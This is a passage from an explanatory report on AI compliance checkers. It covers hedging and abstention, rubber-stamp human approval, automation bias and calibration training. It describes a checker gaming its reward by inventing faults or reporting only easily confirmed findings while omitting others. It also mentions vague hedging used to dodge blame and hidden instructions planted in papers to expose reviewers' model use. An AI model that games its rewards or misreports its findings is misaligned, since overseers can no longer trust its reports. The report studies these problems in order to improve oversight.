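People did best when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. Estimates from the averages in the paper suggest that showing the guess alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. By the break-even formula from the previous section, showing the guess would help only if the AI was right on more than 63% of the deferred images. The researchers had chosen images so that the AI was right on half. Among all the images the filter deferred, it was right on 57.7%, which is still below the break-even rate.

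This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that a verdict with a confidence figure made people rely too much on doubtful sentences. The benefit of the word "deferred" is less certain to carry over to the officer's queue. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the word led people to expect a hard image and concentrate. But participants saw the message on only half the images, although the AI had deferred on all of them. In the officer's queue every file would carry the label, so it would no longer distinguish the files that need extra care. The researchers also doubted that the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

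### Three reasons to be unsure

"Unsure" can mean that evidence is missing, that the evidence conflicts or that the standard is ambiguous. Suppose that the checker cannot settle whether people could look up the agency's 24 contractors before October 2021. With some invented details, its report could take these forms:

| Reason | What the report contains | What the officer does next |
|---|---|---|
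| Missing evidence | No verdict. The file has no notice from before 20 October 2021 and no copies of the agency's printed notices. | Ask the agency for any notice it gave from June 2020 onwards. |
| Conflicting evidence | No verdict. A memo records that the list went online on 12 June 2020, but a saved copy of the page from July has no list. | Get the page's edit history and find out which document is wrong. |
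| Ambiguous standard | No verdict. The agency kept a printed list at its front desk from June 2020. The rule requires access "at any time" and does not define the phrase. | Ask a lawyer or the regulator whether access during office hours is enough. |

A figure such as "60% likely to fail" could mean any of these. The officer who guesses wrong might spend a month collecting documents when the only open question is what "at any time" means.

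Readers supply their own reason if the report gives none. Kim and colleagues inserted hedges at random, then asked participants why the AI had hedged. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting and unreliable sources (52%, compared with 41%).

It also matters which part of the report is uncertain. Suppose a file has to meet ten conditions and the checker is 97% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the file meets all ten is 0.97 to the power of 10, or about 74%. With another file, the checker might be certain of nine conditions and 74% sure of the tenth. "Probably compliant (74%)" describes both files, but a reader would have to check only one condition in the second file and perhaps all ten in the first. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long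 AI answers, similarly separates finding the uncertain part from evaluating it and responding to it.

A checker's stated reason for abstaining may be wrong, as it was for the models that called solvable logic problems unanswerable. Researchers are working on more faithful explanations, and Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a method for explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Better explanations may not be enough to change what people do, since the uncertainty explanations that Warren and colleagues tested did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdicts.

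### Whether hedging is a way to avoid blame

A checker that marks every file "possible breach" will never be plainly wrong. Critics suspect this is the real purpose of hedging, and a few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI hedged to escape responsibility. Nobody can punish a model, so the protection would go to the company that sells or uses it. Similarly, people often prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, and one proposed reason is that words are harder to prove wrong.

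The charge is testable, because a hedge that carries information should go with a different rate of breaches. If the checker writes "possible breach" on 300 of the officer's files and 15 of them break the rule, that is 5%, the same as among all 1,000, and the label is worthless. Numerical hedges are easier still to score. The table applies the average squared gap between probability and outcome to the officer's files, where lower is better:

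| Stated chance of a breach | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every file | 0.250 |
| 5% for every file, the overall rate | 0.048 |
| 100% for each fail, 0% for each pass | 0.043 |
| 54% for each fail, 0.5% for each pass | 0.026 |

A checker that is always vague scores worst, so a company could not rely on vagueness for long if customers scored its verdicts. The last two rows support the usual defence of hedging, that forced certainty discards information. Both rows come from the same checker with the same verdicts, but the third row treats an uncertain "fail" as certain. DeVerna and colleagues also tried prompts that made ChatGPT answer only "true" or "false", and its overall accuracy did not improve.

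Even an informative hedge can shift blame onto the reader. If the checker reports a 1% chance of a breach and the officer closes the file, the officer may have to explain that decision if a breach later comes to light. A cautious officer would then investigate everything, and the checker would save no work. The organisation can prevent this by deciding in advance which probabilities justify closing a file and accepting responsibility for the breaches its rule will miss.

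## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp

An evidence report leaves the decision to a person, so it works as a safeguard only if that person examines the case. Records from Polish job centres, an American health insurer and a programming tool show how often people do. The job centres and the insurer used simple fixed rules instead of AI models, but the staff approving the results were in much the same position as someone approving an AI checker's verdicts.

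### Approval in three workplaces

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their "employment potential". People in the lowest group, about a third of the total, lost access to most kinds of help. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers. The program then calculated the group, which the counsellor could change. Counsellors changed the group in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

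Disagreeing with the program took more effort than agreeing. A counsellor who changed the result had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. Each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

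But the 0.58% figure understates the counsellors' influence. Almost half of them had changed a result at least once, and they could also affect it through the answers they entered. The unemployed person did not see the list of permitted answers, so the counsellor decided which one fitted. Homelessness was not on the list of obstacles to work. One counsellor entered it as "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and as poor self-presentation if the person was dirty. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some staff adjusted the result to suit the person, while many others treated the computer as the final decision-maker. So some counsellors who never overruled the program still used their own judgement, but left no record of it that anyone could check.

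At the insurer Cigna, a program checked whether the company accepted the test on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor had to sign the denial. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had signed more than 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds, and former employees said that the doctors did not see the patients' records.

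Quick signatures also changed which claims the company refused. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so paying the claim had often been cheaper. Signing in batches removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such denials.

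Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. The figures come from internal documents and former employees, many of them anonymous, and do not show how many denials were wrong or how many claims the same system approved. Still, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these sign-offs on denials were rubber stamps even if every denial was correct.

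The most recent figures are for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes code. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before certain actions, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports an earlier figure of 93%.

Anthropic also tested whether people read the requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

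The company published these results to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the check let through. However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have taken more care with their own files. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant requests wear people down, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the check resists attack.

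### Why a high approval rate proves little

If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. In the compliance officer's files, the right approval rate depends on the checker's verdict. A perfect reviewer would confirm 912 of the 917 passes (99.5%) but only 45 of the 83 fails (54%). Confirming 99% of the passes could therefore reflect careful review, but an officer who confirms 99% of the fails is approving nearly all of the mistaken ones.

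We therefore need to know how often a reviewer overrules the output when it is wrong. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *o* the share that the reviewer overrules. Even if every change is an improvement, then

share of errors caught ≤ *o* / *e*.

In Poland, *o* was 0.58%. If the program put 0.58% of people in the wrong group, the counsellors may have corrected every mistake. If it put 20% in the wrong group, they corrected at most 2.9% of the mistakes by changing the result. It is hard to say which error rate is closer to the truth, because people can reasonably disagree about someone's "employment potential".

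Other user behaviour can help to interpret an approval rate. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single requests, so they do push back on some things. They may reject a plan only because they wanted something else, but the rejection does show that they read it. Approval rates can also become a poorer measure of attention as people gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without asking, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

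### Doctors who examined the case

Some people study a case carefully and still follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives these results:

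| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were wrong in more than half of the cases the AI got wrong. The ratings didn't come from a real AI product, and the researchers made 30% of the later ones wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment shows how strongly a trusted system can sway radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often a real one would mislead them.

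Experts were less swayed by AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine people reading brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The result for very experienced readers comes from 30 readings with AI and 30 without, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune.

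People also defer to an AI more when they find it harder to confirm its output independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is another reason to quote documents in an evidence report instead of only linking to them.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual sources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual sources. The difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

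The doctors with GPT-4 may have distrusted its answers, or they may have asked it worse questions than the researchers did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent randomised study, notes that a later trial found a modest improvement. It also cites work suggesting that doctors gain more if they are first trained to use AI.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and a person reviewing a checker's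 output is making one.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most showed people AI advice on every case instead of dividing the cases between people and the AI. Models have improved since then, so the AI probably outperforms the person more often now, which strengthens the earlier argument that a person's approval can add errors.

### The argument that oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued from this kind of evidence that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and that when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the clerk who approved the result instead of the officials who chose the system.

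Green would instead require an agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed form of human oversight works in practice. The public would then have a chance to review that evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The Polish program fits this criticism well. The ministry could point to the counsellors' power to change a result, but counsellors seldom used it and the unemployed had no right of appeal. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. The program ended only after a campaign by a digital-rights group and a 2018 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court.

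The best reply to Green is that a human reviewer can be useful even if they miss most errors. Someone affected by a decision can give a human reviewer facts that are not in the file and demand reasons. In one of the Cigna denials, for example, the company refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because no earlier record showed a deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor then read the medical record and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

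That is a strong argument for appeals but a weaker one for routine approval. The outside doctor had the full record and a determined patient's complaint. The Cigna doctor who signed the original refusal had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Appeals also don't help people who never file one, and by Cigna's estimate, 95% of the people it refused did not appeal.

Green's demand for evidence still holds despite this reply. The EU rules described earlier require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to reverse its output. But people can have that power and almost never use it, as the Polish counsellors did, so an agency should also have to measure how many wrong outputs its staff reverse.

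### A rule that reserved judgement to people

Another way to protect human judgement is to forbid people from handing it to a model. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested two such policies at ICML, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers that year. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper's quality, find its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

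The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. They also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, and the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on 940 papers that had reviewers from both. Reviewers who could use models wrote slightly longer reviews.

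In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban (165 of 732) reported using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy (155 of 425) reported at least one forbidden use. The true rates could be higher or lower, because reviewers chose whether to respond and the organisers left out those they had already caught. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that would make a model insert two telltale phrases into its text, but this exposed model use in only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban.

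The ban had some effect on behaviour. Among reviewers assigned at random, detection software classified 48% of reviews under the ban as written by a person, compared with 35% under the looser policy. Such software makes mistakes, but the gap suggests the policy changed how perhaps 13 in every 100 reviewers wrote. This limits what we can learn from the near-zero effect on scores, which had a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.07 points. If only 13% of reviewers changed their behaviour, their own scores could have moved by as much as half a point without the experiment detecting it.

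The experiment shows how hard it is to enforce a boundary between help and judgement. Under the looser policy, 14.8% of reviewers had a model identify strengths or weaknesses, which was forbidden, and 40.7% had one check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. A reviewer who makes a permitted request, such as asking a model to explain a proof, may still receive a judgement that the proof is wrong. One respondent admitted that a model may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgement. The experiment cannot show how AI verdicts would affect a conference's decisions, because neither policy allowed reviewers to ask a model for a verdict.

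Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful uses of AI often blamed their workload or unclear boundaries. A compliance office that told its officer never to ask a model "Does this file pass?" would probably face both problems, especially if the officer had 2.4 minutes per file. The office could see the officer's decision, but not whether the officer or the model had made the judgement behind it.

### Remedies and their costs

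An office can have the officer record a judgement before the checker's output appears, and it can observe whether this order was followed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this measure and two milder ones, making people wait for the AI's advice and showing it only if they asked. In an experiment with 199 people on choosing ingredients for healthier meals, these measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the most helpful designs the worst ratings, and those who enjoy thinking hard were the main ones to benefit.

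Reviewers for the ICLR 2025 conference also judged first, and an AI system commented on their reviews only after they had submitted them. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomised trial of this system covered more than 20,000 reviews, and that reviewers revised about a quarter of them. The trial shows that judging first can work on a large scale. However, the comments were about vague or unprofessional wording, so a reviewer could accept them without reconsidering the merits of the paper under review.

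Judging first takes a lot of time because the person has to do the whole job before getting any help. The officer could spend nearly half an hour on each of the 83 fails, but not on each of the 1,000 files. Judging first could also backfire where the checker is better than the person, if people are reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

Planting errors lets the office estimate how often the officer catches them, which it can't learn from the approval rate alone. Suppose it adds 20 altered files to the officer's queue over several months and the officer catches ten. The officer's true catch rate on such files is then probably between 27% and 73%. That range is wide but excludes the 13.6% that Anthropic found. Someone has to make the altered files convincing and remove them before they cause trouble. Planting files may also change how people judge real ones. *Reader bias in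 breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that radiologists subconsciously shift their threshold when cancers are more common than usual in the scans they read, and an officer who expects traps might likewise fail more sound files. Anthropic planted only one command per tester, so its experiment does not show whether regular tests make people more careful.

Fully reviewing a random sample is a good way to detect common errors, though it would probably miss the five breaches among the officer's passes, as the earlier audit example showed. If the checker got worse until 5% of its passes were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one bad file about 95% of the time. The officer could read that sample in 20 hours, at 20 minutes a file. Cigna's doctors could have read 300 of the 300,000 files in 50 hours, at ten minutes each. That is half the time they spent signing, and it would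 have let them estimate the share of wrong denials to within about six percentage points.

One possible remedy is a lighter caseload, which many of the ICML reviewers wanted. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands as their sessions grew longer, but they missed about 83% even early on, so less work would not have made most of them attentive. Lighter caseloads also require more staff time. Extending the Polish interviews from 5.2 minutes to 20 would have nearly quadrupled the time counsellors spent on them. None of these studies varied caseloads at random, so we don't know how many more errors people would catch with the extra time.

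A simpler change is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. The Polish software required a written reason only when counsellors overruled it, and Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. An office could ask for a short reason either way, or for none, and stop rewarding speed. People may paste in stock reasons, though, so this works best with planted errors or sampling.

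### Whether a different kind of report is enough

A different output format would not have helped Cigna's patients. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has no time to read an evidence report, and would have signed a batch of reports as quickly as a batch of denials. In Poland, a description of each person's circumstances might have worked better than a score, but counsellors would have needed longer interviews to write one.

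Whether the AI gives a verdict or an evidence report matters more when people examine the case. The radiologists looked at every mammogram, and wrong ratings still misled them. More time alone might not have prevented this. Hiding the rating until they had recorded their own would have given them a judgement to compare it with. The choice of format can therefore make much difference only if an office gives reviewers time to read a report and freedom to disagree with it.

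Some offices don't have the staff to examine every case. If they can correct mistakes easily, they would do better to openly let the checker's verdicts take effect, with random audits and an easy appeal, than to collect signatures from people who haven't read the files. If a mistake would do lasting harm, they should not let the checker's output settle cases they can't examine, whatever form it takes.

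## How to train and test a checker's reporting

An office that wants evidence reports, or verdicts only above a certain confidence, has to get a model to produce them reliably. Most checkers run on general-purpose models, so their behavior depends partly on the companies that trained those models. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave.

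### What developers want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats "epistemic cowardice", or giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a violation of honesty. An example would be a compliance checker that is 95% sure of a breach but reports only "some possible concerns".

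Supporters of evidence reports can also cite the constitution, under which Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning, partly because it talks to so many people that its nudges could affect society more than one adviser's would. But Askell and colleagues add that Claude may share its views and call things false. They also count selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception if the aim is to create a false impression. An evidence report that deliberately gave only the date the Korean agency published its list would break that rule.

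A company that builds a product on Claude can tell Claude to decline certain questions, so the company could set up a checker that never gives verdicts. But it cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them, and Claude should be open about any help it withholds. The checker could therefore tell users that it does not issue verdicts, but it could not tell them that the file does not allow a conclusion when the file plainly does.

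OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

This ranking doesn't determine when a model should abstain, because it allows different penalties for a hedged wrong answer. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 0.8 points and no answer earns zero. If a hedged wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 56% sure. If it loses 10 points, the model should be at least 93% sure.

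OpenAI also wants its models to express doubt in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. A compliance office should ask for percentages, because people interpret words like "likely" so differently.

On legal, medical and financial matters, OpenAI comes close to recommending evidence reports, because it wants the model to inform people and leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. In other areas it seems comfortable with verdicts. In one example, a user asks for a score from 1 to 5 for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and the model replies with just "5". The example is meant to show that the score should be the same whether the student is called Mike or Maria, but OpenAI doesn't object to the bare number. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but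 they mention no change to the ranking.

This guidance doesn't stop a checker from presenting its evidence first. The officer would see the dates before the verdict, or see the verdict only on request. If the officer asks for a verdict and the checker refuses, whether that is acceptable depends on the reason. A checker that refuses because it is unsure is abstaining, which both companies accept. One that is 95% sure but has instructions to withhold verdicts can still be honest if it makes clear that it is withholding an opinion. If it has no such instructions and gives a deliberately vague answer, it breaks Anthropic's rule. The guidance leaves the organisation to set the threshold and decide how much worse a false pass is than a false fail.

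Models also don't always follow such documents. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test had fewer than three conversations per point, and most were simple everyday requests, so it shows little about how a model would report as a checker. GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, was also the checker that graded the replies. It rated each reply from 1 to 7, and Guo and Wolfe counted only a 6 or 7 as compliant, so the percentages depend on their choice of threshold.

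### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is then never the best choice. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

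They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the tester sets that fraction equal to *t*, which gives

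*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a confidence threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.8 requires 4 points and 0.9 requires 9. With a penalty of 4, a model that is 70% sure loses half a point on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains half a point.

The compliance officer needs two penalties, because a false pass does more harm than a false fail. With the costs used earlier for selective verdicts, a checker had to be 98% sure before passing a file and 80% sure before failing one. The formula turns these thresholds into penalties of 49 points for a false pass and 4 for a false fail. Here is how different ways of handling the 1,000 files would score:

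| Policy | Plain accuracy | 4 points off for any error | 49 off for a false pass, 4 for a false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker gives every verdict | 957 | 785 | 560 |
| Checker gives its passes, escalates its fails | 912 | 892 | 667 |
| Clerk passes every file unread | 950 | 750 | −1,500 |
| Every file goes to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clerk scores higher on plain accuracy than a checker that escalates the fail verdicts it is unsure about. Either penalty reverses that order, but only the separate penalties show how much damage the clerk would do.

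Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state its confidence threshold, as some exams tell students how many marks they will lose for a wrong answer. The same model could then be more cautious for some users than for others. They also want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

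Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty for wrong answers makes the model accept the same risk of error whatever the threshold. An earlier method put the threshold in the prompt, but the models did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a new way to train a model to answer or abstain according to the threshold in its prompt. If that works for checkers, one model could serve both the officer who investigates above a 2% chance of a breach and the official who fines only above 75%.

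Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model less cautious. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, standard training in mathematics. Its average on maths tests rose from 46.6% to 67.2%. When the prompt told it to abstain where appropriate, it abstained on 49.9% of the questions that called for abstention, down from 59.5% before the training. But without that instruction, the figure rose from 38.7% to 45.2%, so the training did not simply destroy the model's ability to abstain.

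### Rewarding honest confidence

Penalties for wrong answers affect whether a model answers, but they don't teach it to report a probability. For that, trainers can use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. (The earlier table of scores for the officer's hedged verdicts used its average.) If a checker states a confidence of *q* and its answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected Brier score is

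*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

A lower score is better, and the last term does not depend on *q*. The checker therefore gets its best score by stating *q* = *p*, and it scores worse if it overstates or understates its confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this score in reinforcement learning. Their reward is 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

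| | States 90% | States 50% | States 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer is wrong | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0 |

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its total reward would be zero. A well-calibrated model that answers sincerely, with probability *p* of being right, can expect a reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is never below zero and grows with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

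The logarithmic score, another common rule, lacks this property. It also rewards honest probabilities when used alone, but in the same combined reward, a model that is 50% sure would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

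| | Reward for accuracy only | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Similar questions: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Similar questions: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Similar questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced the model's accuracy, and it made the model's stated confidence moderately useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, where before it had been no better than chance. But on the other sets, confidence and accuracy were still 21 points apart on average, so an office could not rely on the stated confidence without testing it on its own files. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first was right, did nearly as well on similar questions, with a calibration error of 0.07.

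A calibration reward also teaches a model how common each answer was in its training data. Suppose a developer trains the officer's checker on files of which half break the rule, so that it sees plenty of breaches. If the checker catches 90% of breaches and wrongly fails 4% of sound files, a "fail" is right 96% of the time in training, and the checker will learn to state 96% confidence. Among the officer's real files, where breaches are rarer, the right figure is 54%. The developer can correct for this with the formula that forensic scientists use to combine evidence with prior odds, or by recalibrating on files in their natural proportions.

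Li and colleagues object that a low confidence figure often gives users a warning they can't act on. That may be true of someone asking a chatbot a question late at night, but a compliance office can act on the warning by escalating the file.

### Rewarding findings that are real

A checker can reach the right verdict and still give false reasons for it. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical proofs, includes a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. If training rewards only the score, the verifier can give a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults. The system therefore uses a second model to check whether the faults are real.

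The same thing could happen with the Korean agency's file. "Fail: the agency never published its list of contractors" gives the right verdict but a false finding, because the agency published the list in October 2021. A trainer who rewarded only correct verdicts would still reward this report. If an officer repeated the claim in a letter, the agency could easily refute it. The trainer could instead reward the checker only when the verdict is right and the finding survives a second check.

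A second model can often check a finding more easily than the first model could make it. The second model only has to look for evidence on one point, such as a published list, whereas the original checker had to look for every possible breach. An ordinary program can confirm that a quotation appears in the file. But the second model checks only what the report includes, so a checker could earn its reward by reporting one finding that is sure to be confirmed and leaving out three others. Trainers therefore also need files with several known breaches, to see which ones the checker omits. If both models misread a rule in the same way, the second will approve the first one's mistake.

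Li and colleagues tried to improve a model's judgement of reasoning before its maths training began. They trained it on about 70,000 comparisons between two attempts at the same problem, in which a larger model had labelled the more trustworthy attempt. They kept a label only if at least five of the labelling model's eight judgements agreed. The comparisons included cases in which a small model was right and a bigger one wrong, so that the trained model would not learn to prefer the bigger model's style.

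With this extra stage, Qwen3-14B scored 2.2 points higher on maths than with the standard training. It also scored 5.6 points higher on a measure that combines how often it abstained when it should have and how often its abstentions were justified. The method is promising for checkers because they mostly judge other people's reasoning, but the experiment tested only maths and abstention. The labels also came from a single large model, whose eight judgements could all contain the same error.

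### Judging each criticism separately

Two reviewers may both recommend rejecting a paper, one because of a fatal flaw and the other because of its spelling. Comparing recommendations would treat the two reviews as equally good. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues instead had scientists judge each criticism in up to three steps:

1. Is the criticism correct and clearly stated?
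2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. An editor might prefer the AI review if they have time to discard its mistakes rather than forwarding it unread.

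The comparison may make the AI reviewers look better than they are. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained almost nine on average, and a reviewer who lists everything will include more trivia. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from having a limited grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and their supplementary files, or exaggerating minor problems. Losing track of material should worry the compliance officer, whose evidence may be spread over a dozen documents.

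This kind of scoring takes a lot of time. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. An office could still score a sample of findings by checking whether each one is true, whether it affects a condition of the rule, and whether the quoted lines prove it.

It also doesn't measure the faults a reviewer missed, and another expert's review is an unreliable way to identify them. On average, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had made, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. To measure missed faults, testers have to plant faults or use cases whose faults they already know.

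### A set of tests for a checker

An office choosing a checker could run these tests on its own kind of files:

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Errors | False-pass and false-fail rates, separately |
| Confidence | Error rate at each level of coverage |
| Evidence | Share of citations that exist and support the finding |
| Pressure | How often the verdict changes when the evidence has not |
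| Paired cases | Share of pairs in which it decides one case and abstains on the other |

The first test needs many breaches, but a random sample contains few. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses at most 10% of breaches, the office needs to test it on 29 breaches and find that it misses none. If 5% of files break the rule, the office would have to go through about 580 random files to find 29 breaches. Collecting known breaches from past cases takes less work, and the office can then use ordinary sound files to measure the false-fail rate.

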